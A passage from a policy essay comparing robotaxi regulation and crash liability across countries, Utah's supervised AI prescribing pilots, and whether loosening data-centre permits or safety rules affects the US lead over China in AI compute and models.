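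California's cities have much less control, because the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission regulate robotaxis statewide. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that state senator Dave Cortese has complained that Waymo wants to grow with as little local control as possible. A company that needs one state permit instead of one from every city can expand faster, even if the state's rules are strict.

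### Federal bills and exemptions

The federal government sets standards for how manufacturers build vehicles, while states license drivers and decide most questions of liability. Some federal standards assume that every car has a human driver, so a company that removes the steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. Federal law has limited the main exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

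The House of Representatives voted in 2017 to raise the limit to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill. In 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed raising it to 90,000 in his SELF DRIVE Act. The act would also require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles are safe.

Regulators have also loosened rules without new legislation. A truck driver who stops on a highway shoulder must normally put out warning devices such as triangles, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Land Line reports that a federal exemption lets operators of driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora announced its expansion soon afterwards, and plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030. Todd Spencer, who leads an association of independent truck drivers, called the exemption a relaxation of safety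 standards for an industry that resists transparency. Beacons may protect other drivers just as well as triangles, but regulators should compare the two on real roads before the fleet grows a hundredfold.

A person injured by an exempted vehicle can still sue its maker, because federal law preserves liability under ordinary state law even when a company complies with a vehicle safety standard. Regulators can also investigate at any time. They opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

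### Who pays when nobody is driving?

Most traffic law was written for accidents in which somebody was driving. Britain, Germany and China each require someone other than a driver to pay the victim first. That party can usually then recover the money from the manufacturer if the technology was at fault.

Under a 2018 law in Britain, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each approved car drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control.

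Germany relies on the car's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it, to compensate victims. Keepers were already strictly liable for injuries their cars caused and had to carry insurance. When legislators allowed more automated driving, they doubled the limit on this liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. A victim can also sue the manufacturer under EU product liability law.

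China has no single national rule for driverless cars, but Shenzhen adopted its own in 2022. Under that rule, if a driverless car is responsible for an accident, its owner or manager pays. If a defect caused the accident, the owner or manager can recover the money from the manufacturer or seller.

| Place | Who pays the victim first | What the victim must show | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
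| Britain | The car's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The manufacturer, if it was at fault |
| Germany | The keeper, through its insurer | The car's operation caused the injury | The manufacturer, if the car was defective |
| Shenzhen | The owner or manager | The car was responsible under traffic law | The manufacturer or seller, if the car was defective |
| Most American states | Whoever the victim sues successfully | Usually carelessness or a defect | Depends on the verdict and on contracts |

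American law is the least settled of these, but with robotaxis it is usually clear whom to sue. Waymo runs the software, controls the fleet and sells the ride, so it is the obvious defendant. California requires it to show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages. The two sides can still dispute what caused an accident. A cyclist sued Waymo in 2025 after a passenger opened a door into her path. She says the car had stopped illegally beside a bicycle lane and that its system for warning passengers about cyclists failed. The British rule might not settle such a case either, since the insurer could argue that the passenger caused the accident.

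Clear liability has not been enough to put many driverless cars on the road. Britain settled who would pay for crashes in 2018, but ministers planned to bring its full approval system into force only in late 2027. Phoenix had a public driverless service by late 2020 under ordinary American law. The British rule may make the public more willing to accept driverless cars, but permission to operate and working technology have had more influence on when the cars arrive.

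### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest among American states in letting AI make medical decisions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can exempt a company from a state rule for up to 12 months if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

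To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The company's AI system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If it finds no problem, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The system cannot change a dose, start a new medicine or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, when the system covered 190 medicines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

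The first results were fairly good. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that over five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were unnecessary. At those rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 renewals that a doctor would have delayed and 87 unnecessary referrals.

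Those 65 cases are not necessarily errors, and most would probably have done no harm. But agreement with a doctor is a limited test, because the doctor judged each case from information the AI had collected. If the AI's questions didn't cover a new symptom, the AI and the doctor could both approve the same unsafe renewal.

### What Utah waived and what it kept

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends licensing rules but leaves liability in place. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting AI authorise prescription renewals without a professional licence. The agreement also waives some telehealth requirements, including the duty to give patients their medical records. It waives no privacy law, and injured patients keep every legal remedy they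 had before.

If Doctronic's system renews a blood thinner for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer, and she bleeds badly, she can sue the company and the doctor whose name is on the prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that companies must either self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes AI, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has bought a policy that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician.

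The named doctor is less accountable than the office suggests when it tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI approved, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The patient in the example could sue the doctor for damages, but the state would not suspend the doctor's licence over that renewal alone. The division could still act over other misconduct.

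A court would also have to decide what counts as carelessness by an AI system or by a doctor who never saw the case. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Preserving patients' right to sue is useful, but it does not settle what they would have to prove.

### The medical board objects

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

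In KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the board's chairman, Alan Smith, said that patients' medical situations have often changed when he sees them after six months. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, said the system had, if anything, been too cautious. Both could be right, because a system can refer many harmless cases and still miss a rare dangerous one.

The state tightened the pilot and removed two medicines, flecainide for irregular heartbeats and the headache drug butalbital. Doctronic's system could originally have moved to lighter supervision after 250 patients in total. Under the revised terms, a doctor must first approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, so a good record with allergy tablets no longer counts towards lighter supervision for blood thinners.

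Even 250 cases would reveal little about rare harm. If one renewal in every 1,000 caused a serious injury, the first 250 would have a 78% chance of including none. Early reviews can find common mistakes, but the state will depend on later monitoring and on patients who complain or sue to find rare ones.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health's AI start new treatments, which Doctronic's cannot do. A patient scans her face and enters her medical history, and the system scores her acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. It may not treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne. The app costs about $5 a month plus medicine, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

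| Stage of supervision | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, under the original agreement | Next 400 patients, each week |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

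Neither company moves to the next stage automatically. In pilots like Nolla's, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, although its system does different work. After a severe injury or a critical failure, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve every prescription.

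Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes the wider group of pilots that began that month, including one for physical therapy after childbirth. The state now wants outside evaluators to examine new proposals. Complaints from doctors prompted much of this extra scrutiny, so Utah became somewhat stricter while still trying to attract companies.

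### Illinois and the states that might copy Utah

Illinois has barred AI systems from any therapeutic communication with psychotherapy clients since August 2025, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025). Utah instead passed a law that year letting companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that users are talking to AI and limit what they do with personal information.

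Utah's looser rule does not bring it patients from Illinois, so Illinois has little reason to fear losing its health care industry to Utah. This is one reason two such different rules can last.

Utah may still influence other states by example. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. KSL reports that many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. An advocacy group and a company seeking new markets can spread looser rules even if no patient or clinic has moved to Utah.

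A federal decision could matter more than any of these states' decisions. A House bill introduced in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the system, according to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs* (2025). The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for authorisation. If the agency decided that Doctronic's system was a medical device needing its approval, Utah's waiver would not protect the company, because the state can suspend only its own rules.

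### What liability costs a safer machine

Companies have expanded in both fields without winning immunity from injured people's lawsuits. According to the over-deterrence argument, strict liability can keep a safer machine off the market. But the cost of liability may be small if the machine is safe enough. In the earlier illustration, robotaxis have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles. If a company paid $100,000 for each crash, regardless of fault, liability would cost it 8 cents a mile, compared with 44 cents a mile for human drivers, who have 4.4 injury crashes per million miles.

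Prescribing has much less room for error because the fee is low. If one renewal in 100,000 caused an injury costing $200,000, compensation would average $2 per renewal, half of Doctronic's $4 charge. At one in 10,000 it would average $20, and the company would have to raise its price or stop offering the service. An insurer that expected the higher rate would charge too much for the business to be viable. Liability would then stop the unsafe service even though Utah had waived the licensing rule, as long as injured patients could prove their cases and the company or its insurer could pay.

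## Do looser rules decide who leads?

Arizona's light rules attracted Uber's test cars, and Utah's waivers let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions. It is harder to tell whether looser rules can also decide which country leads in AI, though people on both sides of the argument tend to assume they can. Supporters of loosening say China would take the lead if rules were strict. Many opponents accept that safety will mean losing some of the lead and argue that it is worth the loss. But the loss may be very small, and a lead of a few months may not be worth much.

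### What a year's delay costs

The most detailed estimate of what slow construction costs comes from Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. For each country they estimated the cost of construction, chips, electricity and staff, the taxes, the time until the site starts running, and its income over twelve years. They combined these into a single figure for what the project is worth to its owner, which is about $10 billion in the United States. Then they changed one input at a time:

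| Change to the American data centre | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

The data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion of revenue. The owner loses much less than that because most of the money just comes later. Electricity costs under 5% of revenue in the model, so it matters less than many politicians assume. Most of the construction budget goes on chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere.

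These figures are rough. In the model, the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six only $190 million and the six after that $334 million, a pattern with no obvious explanation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the broad trends more than any single number. Their main conclusion, that time to power matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks, would hold even if the estimates were fairly far off. But a government can make up for delays if it spends enough. India's tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a similar data centre, about as much as opening a year sooner.

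The model estimates where a company would most like to build, which is different from who leads in AI. The United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind Finland, India and Canada as well. Finland would not then lead the world in AI, because American companies could build there and still own the chips and the models, although the Finnish government would gain some power to tax and inspect them.

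### Permits, queues and turbines

The model counts time only from when a project has all its major permits and has confirmed how it will get power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left out the earlier planning stage because developers rarely publish how long it takes. The 24 months in this table therefore exclude most of the time Americans spend waiting for permits, and most of those 24 months would remain if the permits were abolished.

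| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22, before any delay from war | Risk of war, and a limited electricity supply |
| United States | 24 | Grid connections and electrical equipment |
| United Kingdom | 34 | Grid connections |
| South Korea | 40 | Late grid upgrades |
| Germany | 42 | A congested grid |
| China | Not in the model | Advanced chips |

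Most of the waiting after approval is for things that officials can't supply by waiving a rule. Large transformers take an average of more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more. A new American power plant typically waits 30 months for permission to connect to the grid, then another 35 months before it starts selling electricity.

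Grid queues depend partly on rules, but loosening the rules may not shorten the queues. Data centres can wait up to seven years for a connection in northern Virginia, which has welcomed them for decades, compared with about three years in California. Easy approval can bring in more projects than the grid can serve, as happened in Texas before it paused connections. Moving one developer to the front of the queue pushes the others back. A country gains compute only if it adds capacity, uses the existing grid better or clears the queue of projects that nobody will build.

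Loose rules probably help most with on-site power. A developer can usually obtain its own gas generators in one to two years, which can bring a data centre's opening forward by a year or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without this option American projects would take about as long as German ones. An 18-month delay would cost the owner $877 million in their model. But a state can quickly permit on-site generation and still limit the exhaust, since a cleaner turbine would power the same chips.

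### What China lacks

In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The European Union had less than 5%. China is short of chips. The AI chips it made in 2025 probably had no more than 4% of the total computing power of those made by the United States and its suppliers. But China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

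The White House was therefore right that China's grid is growing faster, but neither more electricity nor faster permits would give China many more AI systems today, because its tighter limit is chips. In the United States the tighter limit is electricity, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is a bigger problem for his company than any glut of chips. If China obtained far more chips, by making them or because Washington relaxed its export controls, its ability to build quickly would become a serious advantage.

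A more recent comparison looks at companies instead of countries. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs, even counting the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad, according to an IFP estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Slower construction in Virginia would have to continue for a long time to remove that advantage.

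### Better algorithms still need compute

Having 16 times the compute does not make a country's models 16 times as good. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the recent growth in capability came from better algorithms, though compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan compared how well models predict text after the first stage of training with how capable they turn out to be. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction error, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower error of 0.876 but scored only 137. The main difference was reinforcement learning, a second stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward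 its successes. The comparison shows that a developer can fall behind a rival despite having the better model at the end of the first stage, but it does not show that compute is unimportant, because the second stage uses compute too.

Developers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour (human or AI) to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If labour stayed the same, halving a lab's research compute would slow its progress by about 27%, and multiplying that compute by 16 would make progress about three and a half times as fast.

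By this account, restricting compute would slow algorithmic progress as well as large training runs, but less than proportionally. Supporters of faster construction can use the formula to argue that data centres matter even when better algorithms produce most of the gains. Tadepalli instead concludes from it that limiting research compute would be a fairly effective way for a government to slow AI.

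### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to the Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk uses. Those figures compare public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the gap.

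Many arguments about the race still rely on the situation in early 2025. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, noted that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1's release. Abiri's ranking, which put the best Chinese model 1.7% behind, also dates from that time. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's average, so they don't show that the gap has widened. But anyone who expected China to close it within a year or so was wrong.

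Based on how capability has grown with compute, IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. They can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, pick up ideas from American researchers or steal models.

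Because Chinese labs learn so much from American models, a safety test that delays an American release also delays their copies. But the delay can reduce the American lab's sales. If the lab tested a finished model for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab still matched it seven months after it was finished, customers would have the American model for only one month before an alternative appeared. The United States would keep its technical lead, because its lab would still have finished the model seven months earlier.

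Preventing distillation could add more to the lead than faster permits would. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Programming ability is especially hard to protect because customers can see and test the code a model writes, even if the company hides the model's reasoning.

### What safety rules cost

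In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that testing under laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act costs very little compared with training a leading model.

He started with two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed a company would spend $25 million on similar work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, which made testing 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI labs told him staff time, complexity and delay would bring the figure nearer 1%. He added another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

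His figure for training now looks far too high, at least for Anthropic. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Running 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their top speed would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Testing that cost $25 million would be 18% of the cost of that final training run. But a lab also pays for experiments, failed runs and salaries, so its whole research budget is a better comparison than one run.

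Anthropic reported that it used 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, including studies of how models behave and tests of their abilities, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Much of this work was voluntary and some of it probably improved the product, so 6% is likely to overstate the burden of current laws on the company.

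IFP's estimate lets us convert these percentages into time. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds a little over three months.

| What happens to American compute | Advantage over Chinese labs | Reduction in the 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules use up 2% | 15.7 times | 3 days |
| State pauses on construction cut capacity by 4% | 15.4 times | 6 days |
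| Safety work uses up 6% | 15 times | 9 days |
| Labs lose half | 8 times | 3 months |
| Sales of advanced chips to China cut the advantage to 2 times | 2 times | Nearly 10 months |

The 4% comes from Rystad's estimate of the effect of longer state pauses on total capacity by the end of 2029, and assumes that the leading labs would bear a proportional share of the loss. The last row uses an IFP projection that Alexander cites to argue that chip sales matter far more than safety laws. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make the losses up to about twice as large. Even then, ordinary safety rules would shorten the lead by days, and doubling that again would still not make them much of a threat to it.

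Delay is a stronger objection to his argument than expense. A rule making a company wait three months before training its next model would cost almost nothing in fees but could use up much of a seven-month gap. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would voluntarily delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks while it improved its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of seven months, but the gap should shrink by less than that because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects and other American labs have not stopped.

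Safety rules can also help a country stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model could reduce the US lead by far more than a few days. Alexander adds that modest rules now might prevent a small disaster that would lead frightened politicians to pass much harsher rules.

### Rules on using AI

Alexander's calculation covers the companies that train models, but he is more worried about rules on the hospitals, schools and other businesses that use them. His example was Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, which would have required yearly assessments from many organisations with no legal department. No measure of compute includes the cost of those assessments, and some organisations would not have used AI at all. He thinks China expects to trail in models for about a decade and hopes to win by using slightly older ones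 in factories, drones and public services.

Rules on use may therefore have larger effects than rules on training. Britain's full approval system for driverless cars is due about seven years after Phoenix's public service opened, while the loss from training rules is a few days of compute. But a country that starts late can buy a service that others have already made safer, and the delay mainly harms passengers who go without and local companies that miss the chance to learn.

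Keeping AI from prescribing drugs in hospitals would not change which country has the best model. Rules on automated factories or military drones could matter more to national power, but Utah's licensing waivers and the rules on robotaxis offer little evidence about the effects of such rules.

### How long does a lead last?

Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and distillation. That argument has little to do with permits. Egan cites research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in 32 months without extra chips or copying. The lab's compute would normally grow in that time, so it should get there sooner.

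Progress may now be speeding up because AI does more of the research. The evaluation group METR studied this inside Anthropic. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were growing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

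Faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable without making it longer. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every four months and China follows the same path seven months behind. The American models will score about 3.4 times as high as the Chinese ones. If the doubling time falls to two months for both countries, the same seven-month gap means a score about 11 times as high. The lead would grow in months only if the American labs sped up more than the Chinese ones, for instance by using their best models for research without releasing them.

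Nobody knows whether a gap like that would bring a lasting advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme. The case for expecting a short lead in AI to last depends on the fact that a good model can help to design the next one, which a bomb cannot do. It also depends, as Abiri accepts, on the leader doing something decisive while it is still ahead. It could secure its own infrastructure, which would leave it safer even after the lead had gone. It could also try to disable a rival's weapons, but that could start a war.

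A lead could also allow more time for caution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more risks when a rival is close. Amodei similarly says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On this view, a government should want a lead partly so that it can give up some of it for safety.

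People rarely say how large the lead would have to be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington this question and got no clear answer. Chinese models had stayed months behind on repeated tests, but many Americans still described China as catching up or even winning. If every sign of Chinese progress makes the existing lead seem too small, a longer lead will not persuade anyone to slow down. A government that loosens rules now to gain time for safety later would be more credible if it said in advance how many months it needed and how it would use them.
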